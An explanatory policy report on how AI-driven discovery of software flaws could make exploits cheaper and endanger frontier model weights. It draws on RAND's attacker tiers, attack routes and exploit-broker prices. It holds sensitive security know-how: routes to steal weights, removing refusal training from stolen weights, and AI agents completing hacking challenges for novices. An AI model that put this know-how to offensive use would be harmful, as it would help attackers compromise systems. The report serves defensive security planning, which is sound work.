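# Cheap software exploits and the security of frontier AI model weights

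## Model weights, software flaws and the market for exploits

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and they determine how it responds to any input. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has a vast number of them. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly keep the weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could run the model without the company's knowledge, so several companies have published plans for protecting them. Some companies name the attackers they aim to keep out, such as criminal gangs or disloyal staff.

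Breaking into a well-defended computer system often requires an unpatched flaw in its software. Such flaws used to be slow to find, and a working exploit, a tool that takes advantage of one, could be very expensive, so the best exploits were mostly held by states. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the field based on the views of more than 20 experts, that AI now speeds up the search for flaws. If flaws become cheap to find, attackers with modest budgets may be able to reach model weights that only a state could have reached before.

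### Why weights can be copied

Model weights are the product of expensive training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Gekker and colleagues put the investment that weights now represent, including research and development, in the billions.

All this spending produces data, which can be copied. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the weights as amounting to a single computer file and treats obtaining that file as equivalent to training the model. That holds even for a model the company has trained but not yet released.

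RAND assumed that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block as it leaves a network, though a few terabytes will still fit on a portable hard drive. The architecture, meaning the structure into which the weights fit, is much smaller, and an engineer could memorise it. This is partly why RAND thought the weights were more practical to guard than the other ingredients of a model.

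A company cannot keep the weights locked away, though, because they have to be on the machines that answer customers. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, contrasts training with serving customers. Training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters that the developer controls closely, while serving customers spreads the same unchanged weights over rented chips, shared data centres and many locations. More popular models have to be defended in more places.

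### What a thief would gain

Running a stolen model costs much less than training one. RAND estimated that generating text cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. A token is a piece of a word, and four tokens make about three words, so a million words would have cost less than seven dollars. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but RAND thought a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. The main obstacle is hardware, because a frontier model needs a lot of specialised equipment to run.

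The thief would also escape most of the developer's safeguards. Some of these are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model produces, and they stay on the company's servers when the weights are stolen. Companies also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. The stolen copy keeps that training, but whoever holds the weights can undo it with further training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. They expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, though closed models are on average more capable. The developer can correct a model on its own servers for every user at once, but it cannot recall or update a copy on someone else's.

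Sources disagree about how much stolen weights are worth to a thief. According to *CloakLM*, a competitor could serve a stolen model to customers at negligible extra cost and eliminate the original company's advantage. Banerjee doubts this in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, arguing that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price, and that the company could respond to the theft of an unreleased model by releasing its best one. Banerjee also thinks a thief would learn little about how to build the next model, because weights reveal little beyond the architecture, except perhaps where research insights have ended up in the weights themselves.

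Banerjee seems right about open commercial sale, where the thief would have to compete in public with the victim. But a government or criminal group might want a very capable model for private use, with nobody monitoring its requests. *Certified Safe* raises the possibility of military use, and Gekker and colleagues report that many people expect weights to confer geopolitical advantage, which would make them priority targets for intelligence services. The advantage would probably be short-lived. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so a thief who takes a released model gains perhaps some months over someone who waits and downloads a free one, though that may be enough for some purposes.

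### Flaws, exploits and patches

An ordinary lock helps explain the vocabulary of software security. Suppose a manufacturer has sold the same lock to thousands of blocks of flats, and a design mistake lets it open without the right key.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Knowing about the flaw does not by itself give an attacker access. Someone has to build a tool that uses the flaw and works reliably on real systems, and that tool is called an exploit. Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate jobs, and either can be the harder one.

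When a software maker learns of a flaw, it releases a patch. The patch protects only the users who install it, and some take months to do so or never do. Until the maker learns of the flaw, there is no patch, and even the most careful user is exposed. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

An exploit chain is a set of software exploits used in sequence, each taking advantage of a different flaw to get past one layer of defence. Patching any one of those flaws can make the whole chain useless until the attacker finds a substitute.

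Some people who find such mistakes tell the manufacturer. Others sell their exploits to brokers, which resell them, mostly to governments. Some brokers advertise what they will pay, which is one reason outsiders talk about exploits in terms of price.

The comparison with locks is imperfect because an exploit costs nothing to duplicate, and its owner can often use it from another continent against any unpatched copy of the program. But each use risks alerting the victim, and the program's maker may then learn of the flaw. An owner who paid a lot for an exploit therefore has reason to use it sparingly, while someone who can cheaply find another has less reason to hold back.

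### Nine kinds of route to the weights

Software flaws are only one way in. For its 2024 study RAND interviewed 32 experts and drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. It sorted them into nine categories:

- **Running unauthorised code:** using flaws in software, with or without a patch, to make a computer run the attacker's program.
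- **Compromising existing credentials:** tricking staff out of their passwords, guessing them, or using ones that have already been exposed.
- **Undermining the access control system:** attacking the software or encryption that decides who gets in.
- **Bypassing the main security system:** finding a careless setting, a less protected copy or a weaker way to log in.
- **AI-specific attacks:** exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, or imitating a model by studying its answers.
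- **Nontrivial access to data or networks:** tapping lines, picking up signals that equipment gives off, or reaching machines that have no connection to the internet.
- **Unauthorised physical access:** anything from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover.
- **Supply chain attacks:** getting in through the company's suppliers, or through equipment and code that come from outside.
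- **Human intelligence:** bribing or blackmailing employees, or getting an agent hired.

Judging by their names, at least seven of the 38 attack vectors directly exploit software flaws: all four in the first category, two in the access control category and one of the AI-specific ones. Others will often involve such flaws too. Twelve involve physical intrusion or the use of people, and cheaper software exploits do little to help an attacker who plans to bribe an engineer.

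The routes differ enormously in difficulty and attackers combine them, so the fact that seven of the 38 involve flaws does not show how much of the danger flaws account for. RAND counted a route as successful if it brought the attacker nearer to the weights, even if other steps had to follow. A cheap exploit could therefore help an operation that begins with a stolen password and needs a recruited employee to finish, but the operation may still stall without that employee. RAND concluded that strong protection against one category of attack does not protect a company against the others.

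### Leaks, and the absence of a confirmed theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of anybody stealing model weights.

Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023 a member of the message board 4chan posted the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, for download, and they spread across the internet. Meta had intended them for approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023), so a leaker did not need to break into Meta to get them. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that one of its models had leaked too. Referring to these two episodes, RAND counted one certain leak, "and arguably two", of a model among the best then in existence, and noted that nobody could undo it.

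None of the best-known incidents of 2026 is a confirmed theft of weights. In April a group of users gained unauthorised access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, reportedly by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). That is a serious lapse, but a company can revoke access to a model it hosts, which it cannot do once someone else holds the weights. In September three American security agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It extracts some of a model's abilities without touching the weights file, so it is not theft of weights in the ordinary sense. RAND does include distillation among its 38 routes, because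 its study covered the mimicry of weights as well as their theft.

Two incidents in October involved the companies' own systems and offices. Researchers from the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems, but Anthropic said the intrusion had not exposed any weights (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). OpenAI also said it saw no sign of access to its weights after an engineer was arrested on suspicion of bugging a conference room (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*, 2026). Both assurances come from the companies themselves, and no one else is in a position to check them.

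The lack of a confirmed case is fair evidence that criminals have not been stealing and releasing frontier models, but weak evidence about theft by states. Anyone who published stolen weights or tried to sell them would probably attract notice, as the LLaMA leaker did within days, whereas an intelligence service would keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND adds that most such intruders go undiscovered for years.

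### If good exploits stop being expensive

Security specialists commonly judge how secure a system is by how much it would cost to break into. RAND gives the example of an estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. By this reasoning, attackers who cannot afford that price cannot break in.

RAND had doubts about the method well before AI became good at finding flaws. A state that already has the staff and tools can reuse them, so one more attack costs it far less than the full price, and the method makes states look weaker than they are. Cheap flaws also raise a concern about attackers with fewer resources. RAND sorts attacking operations into five tiers by their resources, and it judged that eight of its 38 attack routes were likely to be feasible only for the top one or two tiers. Those judgements applied to 2024,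 and RAND warned that new knowledge and infrastructure could make existing attacks more accessible. If AI brought some of the eight routes within reach of a lower tier, a company that had planned only for that tier would be less well protected than it believed.

Falling discovery costs and falling exploit prices are separate claims that need different evidence. The first means that finding a flaw takes less money, and the second means that a buyer pays less for a working exploit. An exploit's price covers both the search for the flaw and the work of making the exploit reliable, and it depends on how many people want one and how long it is likely to keep working. Prices could even rise while discovery gets cheaper. If software vendors search with the same methods as attackers, they will fix more of their flaws, and working exploits will be scarcer. Prices could also fall for reasons unrelated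 to AI, such as a large buyer leaving the market. And a thief who buys a cheap exploit still has to pay for the rest of the operation, including a way to get several terabytes of data out unnoticed.

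## How security plans sort attackers by budget and skill

Besides an exploit, an attacker needs the skill to use it, time to explore the victim's network, and machines to work from. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that lists the 38 routes to the weights, sorts attackers into five tiers of what it calls operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The tiers combine money, staff, skill, time and existing access. For each tier, RAND describes a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system is strong enough to keep those attackers out.

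RAND defined the tiers, listed the routes, asked 32 experts how likely attackers in each tier were to succeed by each route, and used the answers to decide which defences belong at which level. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies and four had worked at such companies before. The others were six government specialists in information security, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half of the experts had first-hand knowledge of AI companies, though some would also have had to follow the measures they recommended.

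### Five tiers of attacker

RAND defined each tier by describing a hypothetical team. An operation belongs to the tier if it is roughly as capable as that team or less capable. "Infrastructure" in the table means the tools and systems an attacker already has before the operation starts.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1:** amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation | **SL1:** can likely stop amateur attempts |
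| **OC2:** professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | **SL2:** can likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts |
| **OC3:** cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | **SL3:** can likely stop syndicates and insiders |
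| **OC4:** standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | **SL4:** can likely stop most of these operations |
| **OC5:** top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades, and the same kinds of state resources | **SL5:** could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

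The tiers classify individual operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. A capable hacker group's attack counts as OC3 when the group concentrates on one victim, but its low-priority attacks count as OC2. RAND thought the leading states could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while reserving an OC5 effort for a handful of targets. To judge which tier it faces, an AI company therefore has to guess which states are hostile and how badly they want its weights.

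The tiers differ less in funding than their total budgets suggest. The ten criminals in OC3 have $100,000 each for several months of work, while the 100 people in OC4, a state operation, have $100,000 each for a year, so the criminals have more money per month of labour. The state operation's advantages are more people, a wider mix of professions (RAND mentions recruiting human sources and physical operations as well as computer security), far more infrastructure, and the protection of a government. Cheaper exploits would let an attacker do more with the same budget and might make up for some missing expertise, but they would not provide legal cover or a tap on a communications network.

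RAND calls the scale a simplification. The tiers are thresholds along a continuum, and a real attacker may have plenty of money but little skill, or the reverse. RAND advises readers to pick the tier that fits best and adjust their defences where the attackers they worry about differ from it.

Insiders are hard to sort by budget and skill. RAND puts a disgruntled researcher in OC3 with criminal syndicates, even though the researcher has no team of ten and no million dollars. It grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, so SL3 includes the measures for both, which only partly overlap. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could meet SL2 in full and still lose its weights to a disgruntled employee, who may not need an exploit.

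### From expert opinion to a score

RAND listed an attack route if it found evidence that attackers had used it successfully against real systems. Without such evidence, RAND still listed the route if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely to work, or if several of them testified to real cases that had never become public.

The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each tier, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. Several conventions affect how to read these numbers:

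- The victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, so the scores say little about the odds against a company that has invested heavily in defence.
- Each score covers one operation. If many groups try, the chance that one of them succeeds is higher.
- Getting nearer to the weights counts as success, but taking over a random company device with no useful permissions does not.
- The score combines three things: whether the weakness exists in the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the cost and risk.

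RAND also says that a score represents the actor in the tier who is most capable of the attack. The note under the score table instead refers to an arbitrary actor from the tier, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile for a tier as mixed as OC3. The first explanation is more detailed and probably more reliable, since RAND gave those definitions to the experts.

The scores are less precise than they look, so a one-point difference between two tiers is weak evidence of a real difference. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the draft scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of figures. RAND revised the scores over several rounds and held workshops where experts could argue with one another. It describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. It overruled experts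 only when they contradicted the record, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

RAND gave these scores to the seven routes that directly exploit flaws:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
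| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Encryption or authentication flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Code flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

According to the table, an amateur with $1,000 had a roughly even chance of making some progress in an attack on an average company by using a flaw that already had a patch. Companies that were slow to update were exposed to almost everyone in 2024, before AI made new flaws cheaper to find.

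RAND's table also shows that it did not think only states could use zero-days. It gave a well-resourced criminal group a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success with an individual zero-day, and even the route that needs a large supply of them scored 2 for OC3. The eight routes that RAND put out of reach of everyone below OC4 include planting an agent among job applicants, gaining leverage over the company through investments, breaking in with armed men, and picking up the signals that equipment gives off. (The table shows nine routes that score 1 for OC3 and more for a higher tier. RAND's eight is right if one leaves out military takeover, on which only OC5 scores above 1.) Getting past electronic locks and cameras may involve software flaws, and one of the nine routes is deliberately planting a weakness in a security product. But making ordinary flaws cheaper to find would not open most of these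 routes to criminals.

### How scores become security levels

RAND used the scores to decide where each defence should first be required. Its starting rule was to introduce measures against a given attack route at the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 on that route. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so measures against it should start at SL3. Each level also includes everything required by the levels below it.

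If flaws became cheap, the rule, applied mechanically, could respond more to a small gain by a weak attacker than to a large gain by a strong one. Suppose AI raised a criminal group's score for zero-days at scale from 2 to 4, roughly doubling its chance of success. The rule would add nothing to SL3, because a score of 2 was already enough to include that route. But if AI raised the score of a lone professional in OC2 from 1 to 2, the rule would add measures against large supplies of zero-days to SL2, which otherwise consists mainly of good ordinary practice.

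Rather than apply the rule mechanically, RAND also considered how measures interact and whether one defence would hold if another failed, and it settled the lists through repeated consultation with experts. Under the rule, for example, individual zero-days should concern a company from SL2 upwards, because OC2 scores 2 on them. But RAND waits until SL3 to tell defenders to assume the attacker has unexpected capabilities, whether from being an insider, having zero-days or having studied the system for longer than its developers did. It cites large numbers of zero-days only at SL4, as a reason for many overlapping defences.

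The definitions also become more tentative at higher levels. An SL3 system can "likely" stop its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. It also believed that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, which is a serious problem for AI companies whose models answer customers over the internet.

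For each level, RAND published a benchmark listing the measures it considered the minimum. Each benchmark covers the weights during training and research, internal use, customer access over the internet, and use on another organisation's premises. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a test of compliance. A company might reach the same protection by other means, or implement every measure and still leave a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine. A statement that a company "meets SL3" could therefore mean that it has implemented the listed measures or that it can stop OC3 attackers, which is much harder to verify.

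### Two zero-days or fifty

RAND's scheme considers both the price of flaws and the number an attacker holds. Price matters most for the route RAND calls finding and exploiting individual zero-days. The attacker may buy these at market prices that RAND puts between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget, and the most expensive would cost two and a half times an OC3 operation's budget. RAND took the scores from expert judgement and did not calculate them from prices, but they are reasonably consistent with the prices. OC2 scores 2 on this route, and OC3, which could afford many of the flaws on sale, scores 4.

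Attackers can also find their own zero-days, which RAND says generally stay secret longer than purchased ones. RAND cites its 2017 study, in which the median time between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider detecting it was five years. An attacker who finds flaws steadily and uses them sparingly could therefore build up a stock.

Having many zero-days is a separate route in the scheme. RAND had in mind a state that draws on other people's discoveries. China, for instance, requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the product's maker. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use. A state without such arrangements might spy on security researchers or steal from another state's collection. RAND reports that Chinese groups obtained American exploits in this way years before they became public.

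The danger comes from the number of zero-days an attacker has. RAND says that protecting a system against an attacker with two zero-days "looks very different" from protecting it against one with 50. Monitoring software and a modest set of backup defences may stop the attacker with two, but the attacker with 50 probably has one that also defeats the monitoring software.

Adding a second defence helps much less against an attacker with many zero-days than against one with few. Suppose the weights sit behind two unrelated defences, and each zero-day has a 5 per cent chance of defeating each one. An attacker with two zero-days has about a 10 per cent chance of getting past each defence and about a 1 per cent chance of getting past both. With 50 zero-days, those chances rise to about 92 per cent and 85 per cent. These figures are invented, and the actual odds would differ because real flaws are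 not random draws and every attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice.

Fifty is also a lot compared with the number defenders were detecting when RAND was writing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days and tracks their use, had recorded an average of 30 a year in real attacks since 2014. That figure is a minimum because it counts only the ones somebody caught.

RAND's description of zero-days at scale ties a large supply to a privileged position, such as one provided by a law or a well-placed spy. AI might make a large supply possible without such a position. An attacker who used a model to find 50 flaws would pose the problem that RAND associates with 50 zero-days, but would have found them by a method that the 2024 description does not cover. The score of 2 for OC3 is therefore a poor guide to what a criminal group with a capable model could do.

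RAND also separates flaws in widely used software from flaws in whatever a particular target runs, a distinction that affects how large a stock of exploits an attacker needs. Flaws in widely used software are more valuable and harder to find, and large organisations invest in them because they can use the same one in many operations. To exploit a target-specific flaw, an attacker identifies software the victim relies on and then acquires a way into it. If searching for flaws became cheap enough, an attacker interested in one AI company might not need a general stock of exploits, because it could search the products that company uses, provided it could identify and obtain them.

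### What the cost of an attack leaves out

RAND's warning about judging security by the cost of an attack also applies to its own tiers. A system that costs $2 million to break into is not necessarily safe from a criminal operation with $1 million. Each budget in the table covers one specific operation and excludes infrastructure that a state has already paid for.

If a state spends $500,000 developing an exploit and uses it in 20 operations before anyone notices, the average cost is $25,000 per operation. Once the exploit exists, another attack may cost almost nothing extra. A newcomer who wants to attack once has to find the whole $500,000. RAND gives a more extreme example in its discussion of flaws in encryption and authentication. The ability to defeat such a system is very costly to acquire, and RAND expected only a few states to manage it against the fundamental schemes. But a state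 that had this ability could easily use it 10,000 times a year, though each use would raise the risk of discovery.

An exploit's price is therefore a better guide to what attackers can do when they start with little and have to buy or build what they need. These attackers would also gain most if discovery became cheaper, since an established state has already paid for most of what it needs.

### What the experts disagreed about

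The experts' estimates for the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, were much closer together than those for OC4 and OC5. They also largely agreed on what the basic defence levels, SL1 and SL2, should contain. They disagreed over details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser.

The experts disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including the most determined state, which would make the great expense of SL4 and SL5 pointless. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would make SL5 impossible to build. RAND's benchmarks fall between these positions, but that is not evidence that they are right. The most controversial measures were those that would most disrupt a company's work and culture. For example, the experts could not agree on whether a company must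 cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer.

The experts also disagreed about zero-days at scale, which was unusual for a digital attack. Their opinions varied little on most routes involving software, passwords and access controls, but widely on physical break-ins, supply chains and spies. The disagreement about zero-days is understandable, since governments with large supplies keep quiet about them. But it left the row of the table most relevant to cheap zero-day discovery among the least settled, even in 2024.

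The scores describe 2024. RAND put an asterisk beside seven routes that it thought could change very rapidly: all five AI-specific routes, password guessing, and social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attacker. It suspected that targeted phishing, a form of social engineering, would be among the first kinds of attack that AI tools improved. Neither of the two zero-day routes has an asterisk, so RAND did not single out the supply of unknown flaws as likely to change fast.

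RAND did give several reasons to think that its scores might be too low overall. Capable states probably know of methods that nobody else has discovered. RAND also generally assumed that the thief was a foreign state acting in secret, but a company would have much more trouble protecting its weights if its own government were prepared to use its powers against it.

### The same budgets in 2026

RAND has since extended the scheme to the techniques and know-how that go into building a model. These are harder to contain than weights, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack routes and proposes five "insight security levels", matched to the same five tiers of attacker.

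Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the 2024 tier definitions, with budgets running from $1,000 to $1 billion, and do not adjust them for what AI can now do. They also repeat the market price range for zero-days. They do discuss other dangers from AI, such as a coding assistant with broad access revealing restricted code to someone who should not see it, and they acknowledge that their assessments "will need to be revisited" as capabilities advance.

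Timing may be part of the explanation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, but the main expert workshop took place in May 2025, when AI was much less capable at hacking. The 20 participants were also more concerned with human intelligence, meaning bribery, recruitment and careless talk, which they consistently ranked as the most serious threat to this kind of secret.

The 2026 study's list of routes still includes individual zero-days under running unauthorised code, but no longer includes direct access to zero-days at scale. The study listed a route only if, among other things, it required different defences from other routes, so the two may have seemed too similar to list separately. Anyone who relies on the newer list alone will miss the contrast between two zero-days and 50, which has become more important.

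Other RAND researchers were meanwhile measuring how much AI helps unskilled attackers, and their results changed within months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute that gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading AI models of 2025. On the easiest challenge, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. But AI's effects on completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI.

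Then Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to AI models available in April 2026. This time the models did the work themselves through Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model write and run programs on a computer. The person supervising them needed no meaningful knowledge of hacking and did little more than restart stuck processes. The models solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, including some that technically trained people had failed to solve with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot.

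Neither study revises the OC tiers, but the second makes the bottom of the scale look out of date. RAND defines an OC1 attacker as one person with limited expertise, several days and a budget of $1,000. The models needed hours and about 2 per cent of that budget, and they supplied the expertise. RAND's budgets can stay the same, but the abilities it assigned to them in 2024 now look too low.

It is less clear how far up the scale this reaches. The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must retrieve hidden data from a deliberately vulnerable system, and nobody was defending the systems during the test. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that unskilled novices could probably exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they could not already. That would raise the OC1 scores for known flaws, which were never scarce. Finding unknown flaws in well-maintained software,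 and using them while a security team was watching, would be a harder test for a novice with a model, so Sperisen and colleagues call for evaluations with active defenders.

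## What exploit brokers pay, and what the figures measure

In September 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker, advertised payments of $200,000 to $20 million for exploits against iPhones and Android phones (Security Affairs, 2023). Peter Williams, a seller whose contracts later came out in court, earned far less. A manager at an American defence contractor, he stole eight exploit components between 2022 and 2025, sold them to a Russian broker and received $1.3 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury later identified the buyer as Operation Zero.

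Advertising probably explains part of the gap, but the two figures also cover different products sold on different terms. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of software flaws, describes broker prices as "prices for exclusive, working capability", not prices for a flaw alone.

### Flaws, exploits, chains and access

Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, separates four products that people often call "exploits". The most basic is the flaw itself. Most flaws are never weaponized, and the buyers are mainly software makers that want to fix them. A working exploit is worth more because somebody has shown that the flaw gives an attacker something useful. A full chain takes an attacker from first contact with a device, such as a text message, to control of it. Some customers instead pay for access to a target's messages or location for as long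 as they need it.

Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $10,000 to $9 million per submission in 2024 and said it would price partial chains proportionally, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. In March 2025, Operation Zero's offers for Telegram exploits also varied with how complete the exploit was. SecurityWeek reported maximum offers of $500,000 for an exploit that needed one click from the victim, $1.5 million for one that needed no click, and $4 million for a full chain.

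Buying access to a target can cost less than buying an exploit. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) compiles about 150 prices from court records, leaks and news reports. It lists what i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged Chinese security agencies: between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. By comparison, Crowdfense offers $100,000 for one exploit that gives a Windows user extra permissions, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, a study of attacks on network equipment. NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, charged much more for access. Its leaked 2016 price list included a $500,000 installation fee and a further $650,000 for monitoring ten phones.

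### Secrecy, instalments and upkeep

An owner can sell copies of the same exploit to several buyers, but the exploit becomes worthless to all of them once a defender obtains it. *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (2020) models the market as a contest in which attackers bid to prolong an exploit's secrecy and defenders bid to shorten it. A buyer who shares an exploit with strangers has to trust all of them not to expose it, which is a good reason to pay extra for exclusive rights.

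Emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company, list prices for both exclusive and non-exclusive exploits. Hacking Team paid $39,000 to $45,000 each for three non-exclusive exploits for Flash, a browser plug-in, while exclusive exploits for Adobe Reader and Windows cost it $80,500 and $95,000. The exploits targeted different products, so exclusivity explains only some of the price difference.

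Hacking Team paid for two of the Flash exploits in monthly instalments, with half or a little more up front. Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, described similar terms in 2019. The buyer had about two weeks to test an exploit, then paid part of the price if it worked and the rest over three to six months. This arrangement protects the buyer if the software's maker fixes the flaw soon after the sale. Q-recon took a commission of 15 per cent from governments and 17 per cent from companies. Crowdfense's list shows what a researcher might receive, and its customers presumably pay more.

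Exploits also need upkeep, because an update can stop one working even if the software's maker never noticed the flaw. Ellis, relying on the veteran exploit developer Mark Dowd, claims that for the best-defended products upkeep costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months. This is informed opinion from inside the trade, and there are no published accounts to check it against. If it is right, cheaper discovery would not reduce the larger cost unless flaws became so easy to find that owners could replace a broken exploit instead of repairing it.

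A single exploit can attract very different offers. The researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a Linux zero-day to the American government in the 2000s. One agency offered $10,000, which Miller declined. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

### Offers and documented sales to the end of 2025

Most published prices are offers. Zerodium, an American broker founded in 2015, was the first to publish a full price list. CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the EU's institutions, recorded the September 2019 version. Crowdfense's early offers appear in AFCEA's *Bug Bounty Offers Big Bucks* and Cyber Defense Magazine's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million* (2019). In the table below, the sales before 2022 and the 2011 and 2015 offers come from *Confirmed Historical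 Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*.

| Date | Buyer or broker | Product | Amount | Offer or sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | US government agency | Linux zero-day | $50,000 | Sale (seller's own account) |
| 2011 | Endgame, an American company | Subscription to 25 zero-days a year | $2.5 million a year | Offer to customers |
| 2012 | US government contractor | iPhone exploit | $250,000, before commission | Sale (press report) |
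| 2013–15 | Hacking Team | Three non-exclusive Flash exploits | $39,000 to $45,000 each | Sales (leaked emails) |
| 2014 | Hacking Team | Exclusive Windows exploit | $95,000 | Sale (leaked emails) |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | Full chain for iPhone; for Android | $500,000; $100,000 | Offer |
| 2016 | FBI | Exploit chain for unlocking an iPhone | $900,000 | Sale (press reports) |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | Full chains for phones and computers | $500,000 to $3 million | Offer |
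| 2019 | Crowdfense | Full chains for phones | Up to $3 million | Offer |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Full chain for Android; for iPhone | $2.5 million; $2 million | Offer |
| 2022–25 | Operation Zero | Eight stolen exploit components | $1.3 million received, under contracts worth up to $4 million | Sales (court case) |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone and Android exploits | $200,000 to $20 million | Offer |
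| 2024 | Crowdfense | Phone and browser exploits, among others | $10,000 to $9 million | Offer |
| 2024 | RAND's estimate | Individual zero-days | $10,000 to $2.5 million | Market range, not a specific offer or sale |
| March 2025 | Operation Zero | Telegram exploits | Up to $4 million | Offer |

The upper limit of RAND's range matches Zerodium's 2019 offer for Android but is well below what two other brokers were advertising by 2024. However, the largest agreed price for a single item in these records is $2 million, in one of Williams's contracts, so RAND's range may be closer to what people actually paid.

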